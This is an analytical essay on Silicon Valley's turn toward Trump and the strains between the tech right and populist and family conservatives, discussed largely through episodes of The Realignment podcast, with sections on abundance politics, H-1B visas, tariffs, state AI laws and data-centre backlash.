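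Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, argues that a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Musk and Thiel, became radical while the technology world as a whole did not, according to the summary of his interview in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026). He thinks they were reacting against social pressures after the pandemic and against the accountability that the MeToo movement demanded of powerful men. Donations and votes strongly support his claim about who moved. His explanation of why is weaker, because Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in 2016, more than a year before MeToo and almost four years before the pandemic.

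Another objection to Daub is that the rest of the industry may now be following its leaders. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a happy hour for technology magazines in March 2026, where "left-liberals and rabid nationalists" drank together. One party is weak evidence, and people of different politics had presumably drunk together before. A stronger objection is that a company's owners decide what it does, whatever its staff think. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Minkin, and the thousands of employees who had donated to Harris could not stop them.

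Gil Durán, a journalist who once worked for Democratic politicians, thinks an anti-democratic ideology drove the change. He told KQED that he first noticed it in San Francisco's 2022 recall elections, when venture capitalists who called themselves Democrats joined a Republican billionaire to remove four progressive officials. In *Reboot*, a post in his newsletter The Nerd Reich about the conference where Kosloff's panel took place, Durán connected the conference's slogan of a "new reality" with Srinivasan's proposal that technologists build parallel media, parties and universities to replace the existing ones. He also pointed to the number of speakers with links to Thiel, and to Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with something like a chief executive and who made "reboot" a term for remaking government.

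Durán is right that these ideas exist and that rich people have paid attention to them, but the ideas are old. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and Srinivasan was calling for technologists to leave American institutions in 2013, when most of their colleagues were donating to Democrats. Ideas that had been around for 15 years don't by themselves explain why so many people acted in 2024. The recalls don't fit Durán's argument well either, since voters decided them, and Tan, who backed the removal of the district attorney, went on to campaign for moderate Democrats.

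Schleifer's reporting also counts against any theory that assumes donors follow a plan. He told Tech'ed Up that journalists sometimes make large donors look like "savants" carrying out their advisers' perfect plans, when a donor may simply see a senator's advertisement on Twitter and send a million dollars. In 2025 he gave a mixture of causes for the shift. He said it began with distrust of the press during the pandemic, that dissatisfaction with Biden then made people less afraid to be openly conservative, and that the attempt on Trump's life changed the mood again. After the election, many also wanted favours on AI. He thought Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, really had become more conservative, and that his new beliefs were "also politically convenient". An explanation with several causes is harder to refute than one with a single cause, which is both a strength and a weakness, but this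 one fits the sequence of events better than any of the three theories alone.

### Abundance as a way back

If most technology workers never left, Democrats have fewer people to win back than the debate implies. They lost some very large donors and perhaps the goodwill of people like Tan, but they did not lose "the tech industry's vote", as claimed in Harvard Magazine's *Why Is Silicon Valley Turning Conservative?*, an account of a talk by the commentator Van Jones. More than 100 venture capitalists signed a letter supporting Harris in August 2024, so the party had a base to build on even among investors. The title of Lee (2026), *The ‘Tech Left’ Stirs, But It’s Different This Time*, suggests some movement toward the party by January 2026.

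Kosloff has approached the problem through abundance. In the autumn of 2024 he discussed it on Tech Policy Podcast, which is run by the policy group TechFreedom. The notes to the episode, *The Abundance Agenda*, list energy, defence procurement, state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions), coalition-building and the idea's future after the election. The agenda appeals to technologists because a founder who wants to build a reactor or a factory faces the same slow permits and local vetoes as a city that wants to build flats. Unlike a16z's programme, it calls for a government that does more, and does it better, as well as one that obstructs less.

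The best-known statement of the idea is *Abundance*, the 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Kosloff moderated a panel with Thompson at WelcomeFest that year. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), Kosloff said Klein had written his part of the book to reconcile progressives and Silicon Valley, and Thompson nodded emphatically. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, was critical of both Klein and Kosloff, but it thought Kosloff was right about this. It collected five interviews in which Klein called the relationship between liberals and technology dysfunctional or said something similar.

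The group considered this a reason to distrust the book. Part of its criticism was that *Abundance* opens with an imagined future in which AI has shortened the working week and everyone shares the profits, but does not explain how anyone would get the companies to share them. In October 2025 the group added that AI was losing money, so there were no profits to share. It wanted Democrats to end their alliance with Big Tech rather than repair it.

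Klein replies, in an interview the group quotes, that "there's a lot you just can't solve without technology". He thinks the left was so angry with tech companies that it began to give up on technology itself. Supporters of abundance can therefore say that they want clean energy and new medicines without wanting to please Musk. This is a good answer to the charge that the book is a favour to Big Tech, but a weaker one to Kosloff's description of it, because a reconciliation with Silicon Valley has to include some of the people who own it.

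To win those people back, Democrats may have to give up the taxes that would make the imagined future possible. Sharing AI's profits would probably mean taxing them or the fortunes that come from them, and Andreessen gave a tax on unrealised gains as his final reason for leaving. Democrats could offer faster permits and lighter rules for startups without resolving the dispute over taxes. That might be enough for a moderate founder who dislikes Trump, but it seems unlikely to bring back Andreessen, particularly when the right has a version of the same programme, which Kosloff's Niskanen colleague Steve Teles calls "Dark Abundance".

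In 2025 and 2026 Kosloff's episodes turned to another centre-left problem, the lack of a story to tell, which is also the subject of his essay "The Missing Liberal Story". Abundance supplies policies, but voters may not see themselves in an account of permitting reform. The populists' story is easier to tell because it has villains, and technology billionaires are among the most convenient. Democrats who want a popular story and good relations with Silicon Valley will therefore need a different villain.

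## Can the tech right and populist conservatives stay allied?

Vance, the podcast's first guest, had ties to both sides of the alliance that formed in 2024. He had worked for Thiel and invested in startups, but he also wanted government to steer the economy towards workers and families. On 25 July 2024, ten days after Trump chose Vance as his running mate, Kosloff discussed the choice with Oren Cass and Jon Askonas. Their conversation, *J.D. Vance and the Future of the Right*, was a joint episode of The Realignment and The Dynamist (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's podcast. Cass founded American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to put workers ahead of free markets. Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation, which then sponsored Kosloff's podcast.

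According to the episode notes, the panel considered whether Vance could overcome Trump's more conventional views on taxes and regulation, and whether he would press Trump to continue Biden's actions against Google, Amazon and Apple. They also discussed how Vance might influence high-tech manufacturing, defence technology and AI. The notes describe his likely impact as unclear and do not attribute a prediction to any of the three panelists.

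Vance's record gave both camps some hope. Stoller's *Can J.D. Vance's Populist Crusade Succeed?* quotes him telling an antitrust conference that he didn't care whether the main threat to family life was a public or a private body. A populist could agree on principle, and a startup investor could agree if the private body was Google. Two weeks before the panel, Vance had told a Senate hearing that AI rules requested by the largest companies might protect them from competitors. a16z's Little Tech agenda made the same argument. Public support for manufacturing suited both factory workers and funds that invest in weapons startups. In each case the opponent was a large company or China. It was harder to tell what Vance would do if a startup wanted something that workers or parents opposed.

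JD Vance addressed this question as vice-president in March 2025, at a conference a16z held in Washington. He said he belonged to both camps and saw no need for them to fight, because cheap foreign labour had made companies lazy about inventing things. If they could not hire cheaply, they would buy better machines, and workers who used those machines would earn more. Expensive labour does encourage such investment, but his argument covers only machines that make workers more productive, and many AI investors are hoping for machines that do the whole job.

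On antitrust, the early signs favoured the populists. Trump continued the cases against the big platforms and put Gail Slater, a former Vance aide, in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division. She left in February 2026 after clashes with the department's leadership.

### Episode 534

Kosloff discussed the alliance again in February 2025, when he spoke with Askonas in episode 534 of *The Realignment*. Kosloff described a coalition of Trump's MAGA movement, social conservatives, the tech right, and Make America Healthy Again, the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that distrusts drug companies and processed food. He said the presidency's success would depend on whether these groups could work together.

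That claim is probably too strong. A president can satisfy groups with different interests by giving each its own part of the government, as Trump did when he made Kennedy health secretary and Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto. The groups have to cooperate only when they want opposite things from the same decision. But several such decisions followed, and Kosloff was right to expect trouble before most of them.

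Askonas was an advocate as well as an analyst, having just helped to organise "A Future for the Family", a statement that the religious journal First Things published on 29 January. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) announced the statement and argued, much as Kosloff did, that a coalition of pro-family and technological interests had put Trump in the White House and that the two groups now had to govern together. Angelus News reported that the Foundation for American Innovation was a sponsor of the wider initiative. Kosloff was therefore interviewing a fellow of his own sponsor about a project the sponsor also supported.

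### "A Future for the Family"

Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025), in *A Future for the Family*, argued that American technology had developed to serve armies, bureaucracies and companies, without regard for families. They wanted conservatives to welcome innovation but oppose technologies that undermine human goods. Their test was whether a technology supplements such a good or threatens to replace it. By this test, conservatives should accept a tool that helps a parent run a business from home and oppose a chatbot that replaces a girlfriend.

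The test is harder to apply in medicine. IVF bypasses part of natural conception, but most couples who use it are trying to start a family. The statement said policy should support women's natural ability to conceive and bear children rather than "bypass or short-circuit the female body". It also put treating chronic disease ahead of radical life extension, which Thiel has funded for years.

Other principles threatened investors' businesses more directly. Toscano and colleagues wanted to protect people from AI sexual companions, hold social media companies responsible for designs that exploit children, and oppose software built around compulsive use. a16z had led an investment in Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and in July 2025 Musk's company xAI released a flirtatious animated companion. Toscano and colleagues also favoured technology that improves workers' skills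 over technology that replaces them, and wanted to "balance the pace of automation" with help for the industries it hit hardest. Investors in an AI company whose value depends on replacing a large part of the workforce will want automation to happen as fast as possible.

The two sides did agree on some things. The statement supported open-source software, the right to repair one's own devices, flexible work and a renewed manned spaceflight programme, which would be good business for Musk's SpaceX. But it opposed government mandates for electric cars, which was less helpful to Musk's electric car business.

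According to Angelus News, 28 people signed the document. They included Cass, Kevin Roberts of the Heritage Foundation and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, but nobody listed as a technology founder or a partner in a venture fund. The document is therefore better evidence of what family conservatives wanted from the alliance than of what the alliance had agreed on. *Stop Hacking Humans*, a companion essay in The New Atlantis, was less conciliatory than the press release. It said that lobbyists had made conservatives complacent by playing on their fear of big government, and that Trump's "unlikely coalition" now had to choose whether to speed up the use of technology against human nature or reckon with the harm it does.

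### Skilled immigration

The two sides had already had their first public fight in December 2024, over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Each year, 85,000 new ones are available to companies. After Trump chose the former a16z partner Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser, activists on the right attacked Krishnan's support for skilled immigration. Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy defended the visas, but Ramaswamy made the dispute worse by blaming an American culture that valued sleepovers over hard work.

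Olsen (2025), in *In the Time of The Tech Bros*, attributed the quarrel to a difference in outlook. Trump's base prioritizes controlling immigration and protecting religious freedom, while the technologists support legal immigration and are more optimistic about America's future. Jasmine Sun, however, argued on jasmi.news that many of the visas' most enthusiastic defenders were probably Democrats or independents, and that left-wing writers mistook them for members of the tech right because they were founders.

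Trump sided with Musk at first and said he had always liked H-1B visas. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications. For an engineer earning $150,000, the fee equals two-thirds of the first year's salary. Google can pay it more easily than a startup can, so it is the kind of fixed cost that Andreessen and Horowitz complained about in other regulations. The fee mostly spared foreign students who were already in the country, and Trump said in November that America still lacked some of the talent it needed. The restrictionists had gained a good deal, but the programme they wanted to abolish remained.

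Kosloff spoke that October with Reihan Salam, the president of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. They discussed Ramaswamy's comments, the right's growing opposition to H-1B visas and the struggles of working-class immigrant families in New York, according to The Realignment's notes. The notes treat immigration as a matter of culture as well as wages, which may explain why a compromise over numbers is difficult. A higher salary threshold might satisfy someone who worries that foreign engineers undercut American ones, but not someone who thinks the country is changing too much.

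### Trade

Populists did better on trade. Bateman and Cass (2026) describe Cass as a long-standing advocate of tariffs and worker protections who anticipated and influenced many of Trump's policies. He wants tariffs to make manufacturing in America more profitable. Most technology investors wanted cheap components and open markets, and Musk publicly insulted Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro.

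In April 2025 Trump put a tariff of at least 10 per cent on most imports. Nine days later he exempted smartphones, computers and many chips. The populists got the general policy they wanted and the largest technology companies escaped much of it, but startups that imported motors or steel got no such relief. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for many of the tariffs did not authorise them, and he turned to other laws. Importers and states brought the case, so the tech right can't take credit for the ruling.

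Trump's most spectacular break with a technologist was over his tax and spending bill. Musk, who had run the cost-cutting project DOGE, left the government in May 2025 and then attacked the bill for increasing the deficit. Cass, the leading populist economist, also disliked the bill. WNYC's *A 'New Conservative' Take* noted that he had called it "a death march" and had written an article in February on why DOGE would fail.

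Cass returned to Kosloff's programme, The Realignment, that July. The episode, *Oren Cass*, covered the conservative movement since 2016 and *The New Conservatives*, an American Compass collection of essays on trade, immigration, labour, the family and technology. The notes do not include his view of the tech right at that point.

### Children and reproduction

Family conservatives have won several fights over children's use of technology, partly because few politicians want to oppose them. In March 2025 Cox signed a Utah law that requires app stores to check users' ages and get parents' consent before a child downloads an app. Meta liked the idea because it put the burden on Apple and Google. In May Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a complaint. In June the Supreme Court upheld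 a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

Rules on the design of ordinary products made less progress. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Some House Republicans feared that it would encourage censorship. Concern for free speech had helped to unite the right against Big Tech, but it was now also a reason to oppose regulating the companies.

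The technologists had Trump's support on reproduction. Three weeks after the family statement appeared, he ordered his staff to find ways to make IVF cheaper and easier to get. Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* summarises a disagreement between two of the statement's signatories. Roberts thinks the partnership with technologists is more than a tactical alliance against the left, and wants to use "every plausible lever" to increase family size. Nathan Pinkoski expects trouble over IVF and contraception, because the two camps imagine different futures. Both camps worry about falling birth rates, but they can still disagree about how people should have children.

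### State laws on AI

The alliance's clearest test was preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Technology investors said a startup could not follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Many populists also disliked California's regulations, but they wanted conservative states to be free to protect children, workers and artists when Congress did not.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of the bill that Musk attacked. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Institute for Family Studies, which Toscano runs, campaigned against the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban but then abandoned it because she thought it would still endanger laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was narrower than that vote suggests, because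 several senators who had supported the ban joined the majority once it was certain to lose.

After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and called for a federal law that would override state rules but leave child-safety measures alone. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected that an executive order could not override state legislation. He was right about the law, but the threat of being sued or losing money may still discourage a state from acting.

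The Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026) reported a Republican backlash against what it called the "Trump-Sacks" order. The group campaigns against the large technology companies and had an interest in publicising a split. In March, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that the order served "economic elites" at the expense of consumer protections, and so undermined the idea that MAGA had made the Republicans a populist party. But the order's exemption for child safety was a concession to the family conservatives, who had defeated the ban in Congress, where they could find Democratic allies. The tech right did better in the White House because it needed to persuade only Trump.

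### "Dark Abundance"

Some people on the right want to keep the alliance together. In *Varieties of Abundance*, Teles placed "Dark Abundance" among the more technological parts of Trump's coalition. Its supporters think America is falling behind China and has little time to catch up. They want plentiful energy, leadership in AI, better weapons, and large houses where people might have more children. They also want to replace universities, non-profits and government agencies they consider beyond repair.

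Teles distinguished Dark Abundance supporters from national conservatives, who are closer to Cass. Both groups accept industrial policy and want to replace liberal institutions, but they differ over trade and labour. Dark Abundance supporters want foreign competition to keep American companies efficient, and they support new firms, while national conservatives want protection and a settlement between workers and employers. Teles also expected a fight between people who want more AI and crypto and those who would suppress some digital technology, such as online gambling and pornography, to make room for progress in physical industries.

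His categories were "ideal types", intended partly to imagine how these movements might develop, so they don't measure how many people belong to each. But they explain why a shared dislike of liberal institutions has not settled the arguments over tariffs or children. Teles named Salam as an example of Dark Abundance, and Kosloff interviewed Salam two months later. According to Podfriend's listing, Kosloff and Teles discussed tensions between the Dark Abundance "crew" and the movement's left-liberal wings in September 2025, after a conference in Washington, and compared that conference with the national conservatives' conference.

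### Data centres and the midterms

Most of these disputes took place among politicians and intellectuals, but the one over data centres also involved ordinary voters. In Coweta, Oklahoma, one resident set up a petition drive outside his home when the city considered a large data centre next door. Trump had won every county in the state in 2024. Opponents worried about noise, water, farmland and electricity bills, since utilities may spread the cost of new power lines and plants among all their customers. By July 2026 local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

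Trump continued to support building data centres, for which he had ordered faster federal permits and financial incentives in 2025. But Reason (2026) reported in August that much of his party reflected voters' fears about them. Some of the opposition came from conservatives who disliked the subsidies. In his newsletter *Daniel's Digest*, the conservative writer Daniel Horowitz attacked an offer of $77 million in tax breaks for a JPMorgan data centre in New York that had to create only one job. Free-market Republicans who objected to subsidies could therefore oppose the same data centre as populists who objected to higher power bills.

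The technology industry tried to influence the November 2026 midterm elections with money. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposed strict AI regulation and started with more than $100 million in commitments. It was modelled on the crypto industry's Fairshake and supported candidates from both parties. Brookings noted that groups led by technology employees were campaigning for stronger oversight with much smaller budgets.

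According to Brookings, lawmakers from both parties were warning that a handful of companies held too much capital, information and political power. A Republican candidate who accepted the tech industry's money risked hearing the same complaint from his own voters.

Opposition to data centres had divided many Republican politicians from Trump, but Trump remained allied with the investors. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so any federal law to override the states will probably need votes from both parties, and the tech right can't get one by winning over populist conservatives alone. Kosloff is not known to have commented on how the opposition to data centres affected the alliance. When Enjeti returned to the programme in March 2026 to discuss divisions in Trump's movement, he and Kosloff talked about the war with Iran.
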